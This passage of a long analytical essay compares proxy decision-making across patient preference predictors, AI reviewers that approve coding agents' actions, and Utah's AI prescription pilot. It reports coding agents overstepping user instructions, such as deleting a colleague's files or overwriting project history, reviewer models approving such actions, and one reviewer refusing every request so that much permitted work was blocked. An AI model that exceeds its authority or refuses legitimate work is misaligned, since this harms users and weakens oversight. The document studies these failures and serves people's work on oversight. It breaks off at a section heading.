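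In the 1970s, HEW had considered letting some people whom state law classed as incompetent consent to sterilisation if, with procedural safeguards, they could show that they understood it. Gesell refused to approve the change, partly because HEW had not first published it for public comment. The present regulations let a court restore a woman's right to consent, but that doesn't help a patient who has admitted herself to a mental hospital. Medicaid won't pay for her sterilisation while she is there, even if no court has ever questioned her competence.

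## Software that predicts what a patient would have chosen

American law accepts a relative's consent to most treatments other than sterilisation, but in experiments relatives correctly predict what patients want only about 68 per cent of the time. If their task is prediction, a statistical model might do it better, and researchers have proposed such models since 2007. The patient would still be the principal and the hospital the relying party, but the software could either replace the relative as intermediary or only advise her.

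### One rule for every patient

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared relatives' guesses with a rule that gave the same answer for everyone with the same prognosis. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1 per cent chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. It came from surveys of the American public, including one in which 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

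Shalowitz and colleagues applied the rule to scenarios from earlier experiments on surrogates. It matched the patients' own answers in 78.5 per cent of cases, compared with 78.4 per cent for surrogates in the same scenarios. Both scores are probably high because many of these scenarios were easy, involving the patient's current health or familiar subjects such as coma. Many also gave no numerical odds of recovery, so the researchers had the rule predict refusal wherever the description of the outlook was negative.

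A tie is a poor result for relatives, since the rule's only information about the patient was her prognosis. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that doctors could show such predictions to surrogates or, more radically, use them instead of surrogates. People could also state in an advance directive which use they preferred.

### The patient preference predictor

Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, proposed a statistical model, called a patient preference predictor, that would also take account of the patient's personal characteristics. To build it, researchers would put 110 to 130 questions to a representative sample of adults. About 80 of the questions would be about the respondents themselves, including their age, religion, attitude to death and experience of intensive care. Respondents would then say whether they would want treatment in 10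 to 20 scenarios that differed in the respondent's mental impairment, the burden of treatment, and the likelihood and duration of each outcome.

When a patient lost capacity, a doctor would enter her characteristics and circumstances, and the model would estimate how likely she was to want the treatment. Her doctors and surrogate would use the estimate only if they did not know what she wanted and no option was clearly best for her medically.

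Rid and Wendler had no such model to test. They reasoned that if average preferences predicted patients' choices as well as relatives did, a model that also used individual characteristics should do better. They noted that in other fields, statistical predictions had matched expert judgement about 40 per cent of the time and beaten it the other 60 per cent.

They also saw that the data might be incomplete or wrong. People who dislike thinking about incapacity may refuse to answer the survey, and they are also likely to leave no instructions. Much of the information about a patient would have to come from her relatives. If a son wrongly assumes that his mother shares his faith, he will enter his religious views as hers, and the model's prediction will reflect his mistake.

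### A model trained on one person's words

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed taking a large language model, the kind of AI that runs chatbots, and training it further on text by or about the individual patient. This could include her emails, social media posts, health records and answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. After she lost capacity, her relatives could answer questions too.

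The model would predict which treatments the patient would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how strong and certain these preferences were. Relatives with legal authority would decide how to use its predictions.

Earp and colleagues give the example of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A model based on population data might predict that most women like her would refuse it, while one trained on her own writing might predict that she would want it.

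The model may add little if the patient wrote about feeding tubes, because her husband could read what she wrote. Software could find one important email among 20,000, but so could an ordinary search. If she never wrote about feeding tubes, her emails may hold nothing relevant. The model would be most useful if it could infer her medical preferences from her writing about other things, but that ability is also the hardest to establish.

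*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, published by the same group in April 2026, reports that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a version under development in Singapore that learns a person's priorities by taking her through structured scenarios. This version relies less on old emails, but she has to take part while she still has capacity.

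### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In the most relevant recent test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) compared software with people's own partners, using data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing. The researchers trained three models to predict whether a participant would want CPR if her heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic data, another used information that health records would probably contain, and the third added richer information about her preferences. They repeatedly trained each model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. Accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

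This is better evidence than the tie in 2007, because the researchers trained models on individual data and compared them with partners in the same sample. But it covers only one treatment, and the score of 70.6 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how many participants wanted CPR. Among the American patients in Layde and colleagues' study, always answering "yes" would have been right 71 per cent of the time. The Swiss participants may have been more evenly divided, which would make that score more impressive.

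Two other tests used GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, to predict the choices of synthetic patients, which are computer-generated respondents based on real patients' answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 of them from the answers of people with a history of cancer. Each made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, side effects on health and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy.

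In May 2026 the same researchers reported on 605 synthetic kidney patients in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*. Given one of a patient's earlier choices, GPT-4 predicted with 75.5 per cent accuracy which of two kidneys she would choose. Given five, its accuracy was 80 per cent.

| Test | Whose choices | Accuracy | Compared with relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalowitz and colleagues, 2007 | Patients in earlier experiments | 78.5% | No real difference |
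| *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025 | 1,811 Swiss participants | Up to 70.6% | Better than partners |
| Cheng and colleagues, cancer | 50 synthetic patients | 70.5% | No direct comparison |
| Cheng and colleagues, kidneys | 605 synthetic patients | Up to 80.0% | No direct comparison |

The percentages in the table come from different questions, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Synthetic patients are also only as complex as the statistical model that produced them, and they have no relatives who could be asked what they would choose.

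Language models may not be the best tool for every version of this task. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether models could learn individuals' views on which patient should receive a donated kidney. Showing language models 20 of a person's earlier decisions barely improved the models' predictions. A small neural network trained on the same examples correctly predicted 82 per cent of the person's other decisions in cases where the person had to pick a patient. These were moral judgements about strangers, so the result may not apply to people's choices about their own treatment.

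Earp and colleagues take encouragement from a study in which language models simulated 1,052 people after interviewing each for two hours. On a general social survey, the simulations' agreement with the real people was about 85 per cent of the people's agreement with their own answers two weeks later. That is not the same as 85 per cent accuracy. If people repeated 80 per cent of their own answers, the simulations would have matched

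0.85 × 0.80 = 68 per cent

of them.

There is also some doubt about what these models should predict. Earp and colleagues now say the aim is to find the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if fear would have led her to refuse it. A morbid fear of needles, for example, would not be a reason to withhold an intravenous drug. But the tests score a model on whether it reproduces people's stated choices, so a model that correctly allowed for her phobia could score lower.

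### What 80 per cent accuracy can hide

Suppose that 80 per cent of patients with some condition would refuse a ventilator and 20 per cent would want one. A program that always predicts refusal is right 80 per cent of the time without any information about the individual. Now suppose that relatives are right about three-quarters of the patients in each group. For every 1,000 patients, the results are:

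| Correct predictions | Always "refuse" | Relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Among 800 who would refuse | 800 | 600 |
| Among 200 who want the ventilator | 0 | 150 |
| Total | 800 | 750 |

The program is more accurate, but it fails every patient who wants the ventilator. Relatives make 250 mistakes, of which only 50 deny a patient a ventilator she wants. The other 200 put someone on a ventilator she would have refused. That is a serious wrong too, but doctors can take her off it, whereas a patient who needed one and did not get it may be dead. If wrongly withholding the ventilator is w times as bad as wrongly providing it, relatives do better overall when

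200w > 50w + 200,

which means when w is more than about 1.3.

More information about patients would help some of the minority. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 belong to a religious community in which 90 want the ventilator. A program that predicts "yes" for this community and "no" for everyone else is right 880 times. It is still wrong about 110 of the 200 patients who want the ventilator, and it is now wrong about the 10 community members who would refuse it.

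Overall accuracy can hide bias in the same way. If a program is right for 82 per cent of the majority but only 42 per cent of a minority that makes up 5 per cent of patients, its overall accuracy is still 80 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, warns about patients whose preferences are unusual for their age or sex, or whom the training data represent poorly. The critics Starke and Jox point out that a language model might also fall back on the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can adjust how heavily a model relies on the patient's own data. That may work, but to check, a hospital would need accuracy figures for each group of patients, and separate figures for those who want treatment and those who don't.

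### Whether accuracy confers authority

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others should act on the answer. Making the model more accurate improves the answer but doesn't settle who should act on it.

If software predicts a patient's choices better than a relative does, it may seem to pass Raz's first test, because by following it she would more often choose what the patient wanted. But as with Darwall's pension expert, she can use the prediction without having to obey it, and she can combine it with information the software lacks, such as what the patient said last Tuesday. On Darwall's view, a better prediction would not entitle the software to decide.

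Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, draw on an argument by the philosophers Buchanan and Brock that a patient who makes an advance directive exercises her right to decide, as well as providing evidence of what she would choose. A prediction, however accurate, provides only evidence. A pollster who could predict every vote in a town would likewise have no right to fill in the ballots.

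This is a good reason to put a patient's directive above any prediction, but not to put her relatives above the software, because a daughter's guess is not her mother's act either. If the daughter has authority, it is because her mother or the law appointed her, and a hospital can ask her to explain her decision. Many other objections to prediction software also apply to relatives.

### The patient's reasons and other people's statistics

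Some critics argue that a decision for a patient should rest on reasons she would have accepted. A preference predictor could use a devout woman's faith, her age and the region where she was born to predict whether she would refuse treatment, but she might regard only her faith as a reason to refuse.

Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, thought that Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler had convincingly answered this kind of objection. They imagine a patient who did not want anyone to consider her birthplace, although including it would raise the chance of a correct prediction from 55 to 75 per cent. They reply that the software treats her birthplace as evidence of which treatment she wants, not as a reason for giving her that treatment. Leaving her birthplace out would respect her wish about the procedure but make her less likely to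 get the treatment she wanted.

Earp and colleagues add that nobody expects relatives to meet the critics' standard. If a husband correctly remembers that his wife would refuse dialysis, doctors accept his answer even if he never understood why she would. A personalised model might also point to a reason, such as an old email in which the patient wrote that he would never want to live in the state his friend's father was in. The family can check that the email exists and decide how much weight to give it, though they can't easily tell whether it produced the prediction.

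Mainz's own objection is that people may care how others predict their preferences. A woman might not mind a model that used her medical records but hate one that used her private messages. Letting her opt out solves the problem if someone asks her in time. If nobody does, her relatives must guess whether she would have accepted the software before they can use it to predict her choice of treatment.

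Another criticism is that facts about a group are the wrong kind of evidence about a person. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared preference prediction to a court case over an accident involving a blue bus. Many lawyers would not hold a company liable merely because it owned 99 per cent of the blue buses in town. Jardas and his co-authors answer that a court starts with a presumption in the defendant's favour, whereas many hard medical cases have no default treatment to overturn. That reply is weaker for CPR, because doctors normally attempt it unless they know that the patient objected.

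They also point out that a predictor can use individual evidence alongside statistics. In the ventilator example, the odds are 4 to 1 that a patient would refuse. Suppose her sister remembers her saying that she would want doctors to try everything, and that patients who want a ventilator are eight times as likely to have said this as those who don't. The odds in favour of the ventilator become

(1/4) × 8 = 2,

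or 2 to 1. The group figure was a reasonable starting point, but acting on it without speaking to the sister would have been a mistake.

### What happens to the relatives

Some writers think a family has its own claim to decide, whatever the patient would have chosen. Earp and colleagues report that Jardas, Wasserman and Wendler reply that accepting this would radically change the law in many places. If the point is instead that patients want their families involved, hospitals can give families the prediction and let them decide. Only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to family involvement when told that relatives often do not know what a patient wants.

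*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported using software to predict a patient's preferences, but a common view was that surrogates should control how it is used. Some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. The five who would not use it said they had decided according to the patient's best interests, so a prediction of what the patient would have chosen would not have helped them.

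Advice may also be hard to refuse. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* raises the possibility that doctors and relatives might have a moral or even legal duty to follow a personalised model if it were accurate enough. A son who disagreed with it would then have to justify himself to the hospital. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that a family could choose not to see the prediction. But a son who stands to inherit might look suspicious if he declined to see it. His decision might also be the one that most needs explaining, so the extra scrutiny could protect some patients while making it harder for honest relatives to speak up.

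It is unknown whether the software would make deciding easier for relatives. Some would be glad to share the responsibility, but others might have felt sure of their decision until they read that it had a 30 per cent chance of being wrong.

### Advice, default or advance authorisation

Prediction software can do the most good for the least risk when it is used only to advise the surrogate. She keeps the authority to decide and can reject the prediction if she has information that the model lacks. The hospital can also hold a person accountable for the decision. In the largest survey of patients' views on such software as of 2022, 54 per cent wanted their families to receive the prediction, and 15 per cent did not want anyone to use the software.

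Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Use of a patient preference predictor to help make medical decisions*, also considered making the prediction a default. Funer and Hempeler explain that doctors would follow a weak default unless the surrogate objected, and a strong default unless they had a compelling reason to think the prediction conflicted with the patient's values. In the same survey, 18 per cent of patients wanted doctors to follow the prediction unless the family objected, and 7 per cent wanted them to follow it regardless.

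A default would put the most pressure on relatives who are timid or arrive late, and it would let a mistaken prediction take effect without anyone deciding to accept it. The case for a default is much stronger when a patient has no relatives or friends to speak for her. The alternative is then often a doctor's guess, and Shalowitz and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors predicted patients' wishes even less accurately than surrogates did. A doctor should still have to look for evidence about the individual and take responsibility for the decision.

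A patient could also authorise the software in advance. Its authority would then come from her, even if it predicted her choices no more accurately than her brother. She might prefer it because her brother would find the decision unbearable, or because they haven't spoken in years. But she would need to know how well it predicts the choices of people like her, what data it uses, and who could change it after she signed.

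Probably few people would take this step, since most Americans have not completed any advance directive. Those willing to could also have the software draft an advance directive while they still have capacity, an idea Earp and colleagues credit to two of their commentators. A patient could then correct the draft before approving it, for example if the model wrongly predicted that she would refuse a ventilator.

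## An AI reviewer that approves a coding agent's actions for its user

Researchers designed preference predictors for patients who cannot say what they want. Many programmers now let software estimate what they would approve, even though they are at the keyboard and could answer for themselves.

A coding agent is an AI program that does programming tasks by reading and editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Some commands, such as those that delete a database or publish a password, do damage that is hard to undo, so the software that runs the agent shows the user a permission prompt before many actions. The user is the principal, because the agent works for her and on her files. If she hands the prompts to an AI reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks each action, the reviewer becomes the intermediary. The relying party is the software that runs the command as soon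 as it is approved.

### How auto mode works

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it used to ask before every file edit and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Users who disliked this could switch off the checks. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an option in between, in which an AI reviewer checks actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in this mode from 14 August. Users who had already set a different default kept it.

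The user's own rules come first, and they can allow a particular command, forbid it, or require the agent to ask her first. The software then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, where she can usually reverse a bad change. Most other actions go to the reviewer, which works in two stages according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A fast filter answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reconsiders it, reasoning at length before deciding.

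The reviewer has to judge what a command would do and whether the user authorised it. It treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Suppose she asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (abandoned lines of work in a project), and the agent lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete them. The reviewer should block this, because she may have meant only the copies on her own machine. The reviewer sees her messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because it might be persuaded by them to make a bad decision.

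The user can lift many of the reviewer's blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but Anthropic requires her to name the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch the agent may overwrite. The reviewer also enforces limits she has stated, for example that nothing goes live until she has looked at it. But these limits aren't stored as rules, so a limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space.

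Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve some actions, including sending the user's code or secrets to an outside destination. If the user wants such an action taken, she must leave auto mode or run the command herself. As with sterilisation under Medicaid, nobody else can give approval on her behalf.

After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the prompts go back to the user until she approves one. When the agent runs unattended, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

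### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area in which it can edit certain files and run routine commands without approval. It needs permission only to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a feature that sends requests for permission to a second agent instead of the user, and calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

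| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the default? | Yes, on most plans | No, the user selects it |
| What skips the reviewer | Reading files, edits in the project folder | Whatever the sandbox allows |
| What the reviewer receives | User's messages, agent's commands | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of commands |
| When repeated blocks interrupt the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

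*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who would have faced 720 prompts without the reviewer.

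OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* adds that the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. If she approves an action the reviewer has denied, the agent may retry that exact action once, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let her override that kind of denial. An employer can write part of that policy, so the reviewer may be enforcing the employer's wishes as well as estimating the user's.

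### Why people stop reading the prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but that doesn't prove they are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9 per cent.

Anthropic found that, by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

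Reading a prompt carefully may not help much either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands rather than their effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports the researchers examined, and automatic approval contributed to 80.

Something similar happens when people review finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments. The changes had not become smaller, and the approval rate for changes written by humans fell in the same projects over the same period. Some of the increase may be earned trust, since people learn which jobs an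 agent does well, but the drop in comments suggests they were also looking less closely.

### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

To compare people with its reviewer directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

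Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the dangerous command. The AI reviewer blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89 per cent. Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
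| Reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A system that required both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. By answering every prompt, the testers would therefore have stopped six commands that the reviewer had approved, adding about half a percentage point.

If testers and reviewer had made their mistakes independently, both would have missed about

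910 × 116 / 1,053 ≈ 100

commands. They missed 110, a correlation between their errors of about 0.09. That is low, but the pattern behind it is discouraging. Testers stopped 15 per cent of the commands that the reviewer also blocked and only 5 per cent of those it let through, so they were least help where the reviewer needed it most.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose own database is at stake might look harder. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The fall over a session could partly reflect differences between the testers who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't.

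Using a clearly dangerous command favoured the reviewer, because recognising danger is easier than recognising that a user has asked for a risky action, which the experiment didn't test. It also didn't count wrongly blocked actions, and a program that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. The result is good evidence against relying on a tired person to click through prompts, but much weaker evidence that the reviewer can identify what the person wants.

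### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

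These are shares of flagged sessions, so which mode looks safer overall depends on how often each gets flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. Then 63 flagged manual sessions and 72 flagged automatic ones would contain serious harm, so auto mode would look slightly worse.

Users also chose their mode, and some chose manual approval because the work was dangerous. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches off auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if the people approving them are careful. The grader was also a model, and it may have missed the same kinds of harm that the AI reviewer misses, which would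 make auto mode look safer than it is.

### Blocking the wrong things

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent. The second stage allows most of the harmless actions that the filter would block, but it also lets through more of the dangerous ones. The full system missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

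Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer at OpenAI approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of actions that users had approved themselves, so it rarely blocks what users would allow. The other 0.9 per cent weren't necessarily mistakes, because people who approve by habit can approve actions they should have denied. In artificial cases where an agent overstepped its instructions, the reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of the actions.

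An independent test gave much worse figures. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The three reviewers approved 54 to 93 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed, and blocked 10 to 37 per cent of permitted ones. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 11 of 24 forbidden actions (46 per cent) and 19 of 52 permitted ones (37 per cent), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

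Much of the gap comes from the tasks, which are largely deletions and cancellations. These make a reviewer suspicious even when the user wants them, whereas most commands in an ordinary working day are harmless. The benchmark also deliberately leaves the limits of each request vague.

### What the user didn't say

In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old test files for a range of tickets but doesn't say that she means only her own. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 forbidden actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so no reviewer, however capable, could have found it in either place.

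So they added a sentence to each request stating whose files, which environment and which part of the software the agent could touch. They then had the reviewers judge the same recorded actions again.

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

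Both kinds of error fell because the reviewers had information they previously lacked. A reviewer that is merely stricter normally blocks more permitted actions along with more forbidden ones. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Real users will do less well, since the researchers took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key and a busy programmer may forget a limit that matters.

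Using a stronger model did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 5.5 as its reviewer, Claude Code let through 1 of 24 forbidden actions instead of 10, but this was because the model refused every request that reached the second stage, and the software treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Reviewers can also misread what the user did say. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer had recognised the danger but accepted something too weak as consent. For instance, it took a user's request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history, or treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one later.

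Codex's reviewer had a different weakness. Even with the limits spelled out, it approved 16 of 30 forbidden actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and of medium risk, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. An ordinary agent who spends his principal's money without permission exceeds his authority even if the sum is small. A reviewer that weighs authority against risk will approve some of these small breaches.

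### Plans and prompts

Claude Code can also plan before changing anything. It reads the relevant files, describes the steps it would take, and waits for the user's approval. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of these plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission prompts.

Some of those rejections are requests for changes, because the option that refuses a plan also lets the user tell the agent what to alter. But asking for changes suggests she has read the plan. The agent presents a plan in ordinary language before it starts work, and the plan covers things she has opinions about, such as whether to rewrite a module or patch it. A permission prompt, by contrast, interrupts her halfway through the work with a line of code, and saying no mostly delays a job she wants finished.

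This resembles Justice Ginsburg's distinction between a client's objectives and the means of achieving them. The user is the authority on what she wants built and whose files are off limits, but she has no special insight into the agent's two-hundredth command. If she spends five minutes on the plan and writes down its limits, the reviewer can check commands against them, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it will do so far better than it would without them.

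Experienced users seem to move their attention in a similar way, no longer answering every prompt but still supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports usage data showing that they turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often.

The engineers Vorwerck interviewed keep some decisions for themselves for other reasons. One at the health technology company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails, because he doesn't like the agent acting on his behalf with another person. A reviewer might judge those messages perfectly well, but he would rather judge them himself, as in Raz's example of choosing one's own friends.

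### Reviewers that share the agent's mistakes

By default, Claude Code's reviewer is another Claude model, and when OpenAI introduced Auto-review, its reviewer was one of OpenAI's own models. If the agent misunderstands a vague request, a reviewer with similar training may misunderstand it in the same way. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer prevents the agent from persuading it, but the two models can still independently misread the request in the same way.

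Choosing a reviewer from another company may help less as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right. The study built on a measure, κ, that allows for this as Cohen's kappa allows for lucky agreement between surrogates and patients. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes should both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If the real figure is 91 per cent, κ is 0.5, and the two are wrong together on 5.5 per cent of questions instead of 1 per cent. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities the models gave each answer. They then sorted the models into five groups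 by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its group, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

They also had nine models judge other models' written answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. A reviewer may therefore be most lenient towards the agents whose errors it is least able to detect. However, the evidence comes from models from around 2024 answering exam questions, and a correlation doesn't show that similarity caused the higher marks.

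Shared mistakes reduce the value of a second AI reviewer without destroying it. Suppose one joined the first in the 1,053-tester study, also missing 11 per cent of dangerous commands, with errors correlated at 0.25, the figure Gorbett and colleagues found between models' written answers. By the formula for two reviewers, both would miss

0.11² + 0.25 × 0.11 × 0.89 ≈ 3.7 per cent,

or about 39 commands. The reviewer and the testers together missed 110. The testers' errors were less correlated with the reviewer's, but they made so many that this hardly mattered.

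Adding a second reviewer increases wrongful refusals. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 1,215 access requests with fully written rules, such as whether Bob may view a certain folder. The best single reviewer wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. Requiring a second reviewer to approve as well prevented the one wrong approval but refused another 171 legitimate requests. The second reviewer would be worthwhile only if the wrong approval did more harm than those 171 refusals. People whose requests keep being refused may also switch the reviewers off.

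Outside testing against deliberate attacks also led Anthropic to strengthen its reviewer, which cut the share it missed from 12 to 7 per cent.

### Who answers for a bad approval

The Gusto engineer told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." The companies' own warnings support this. Anthropic says auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises against using it in place of human review for sensitive operations. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "not a deterministic security guarantee".

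It is unclear how a court would divide a loss. A wife whose solicitor gave her bad advice can sue him, and a British worker who signs a settlement agreement knows that her adviser is covered by insurance or an indemnity. An AI reviewer has no money and no licence. A claim would have to be against the company that supplies it, the employer that switched it on, or the user.

It is easier to hold the user responsible for what the reviewer approves when she selected it, as a Codex user does, than when it was on by default. Anthropic shows users a notice the first time auto mode starts by default, but a user who clicks past it has barely authorised anyone to decide for her. Her colleague's position is even stranger, because if the agent deletes his files, he loses his work after a program he didn't choose approved the command on her behalf without her seeing it.

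### Utah's staged handover

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The state had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians in that pilot review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

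The first stage can reveal that a system is bad, but passing it doesn't prove that the system is good. If a system makes harmful errors at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives an approximate upper limit of 3/n on the error rate. A clean record over 100 patients is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 per cent, and a clean record over 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6 per cent. These limits assume that the physicians notice every mistake, but a doctor who has approved 90 sensible acne creams may give the next one no more thought than the testers gave their fiftieth prompt.

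From the 101st patient on, a mistake reaches the patient before a physician sees it. That is tolerable for most acne creams, because the patient can stop using one that irritates her skin, but it would be a poor arrangement for a command that erases a company's only copy of its records.

Utah was also more explicit about responsibility. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company runs for 12 months and states that it isn't an endorsement. A user who is physically harmed keeps any claim against the company under laws the agreement doesn't waive.

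Anthropic tested auto mode for months before making it the default, but a new user gets no trial period that compares the reviewer's decisions with hers on her own projects. The reviewer decides for her from the start. Copying Utah's first stage would mean returning to the prompts that people approve without reading. The weekly sample would be easier to copy. Once a week, when no job is waiting for her answer, a programmer could read 20 approved commands and write a rule against any she would have refused.

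## AI designs that act on what an overseer would approve after long thought

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described an agent that chooses each action by estimating what its overseer would think of it, whereas an AI reviewer checks actions that a coding agent has already chosen. The overseer, Hugh, is the principal. The agent, Arthur, is both the intermediary, because its estimate replaces Hugh's own judgement, and the relying party, because it acts on that estimate.

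### One decision, step by step

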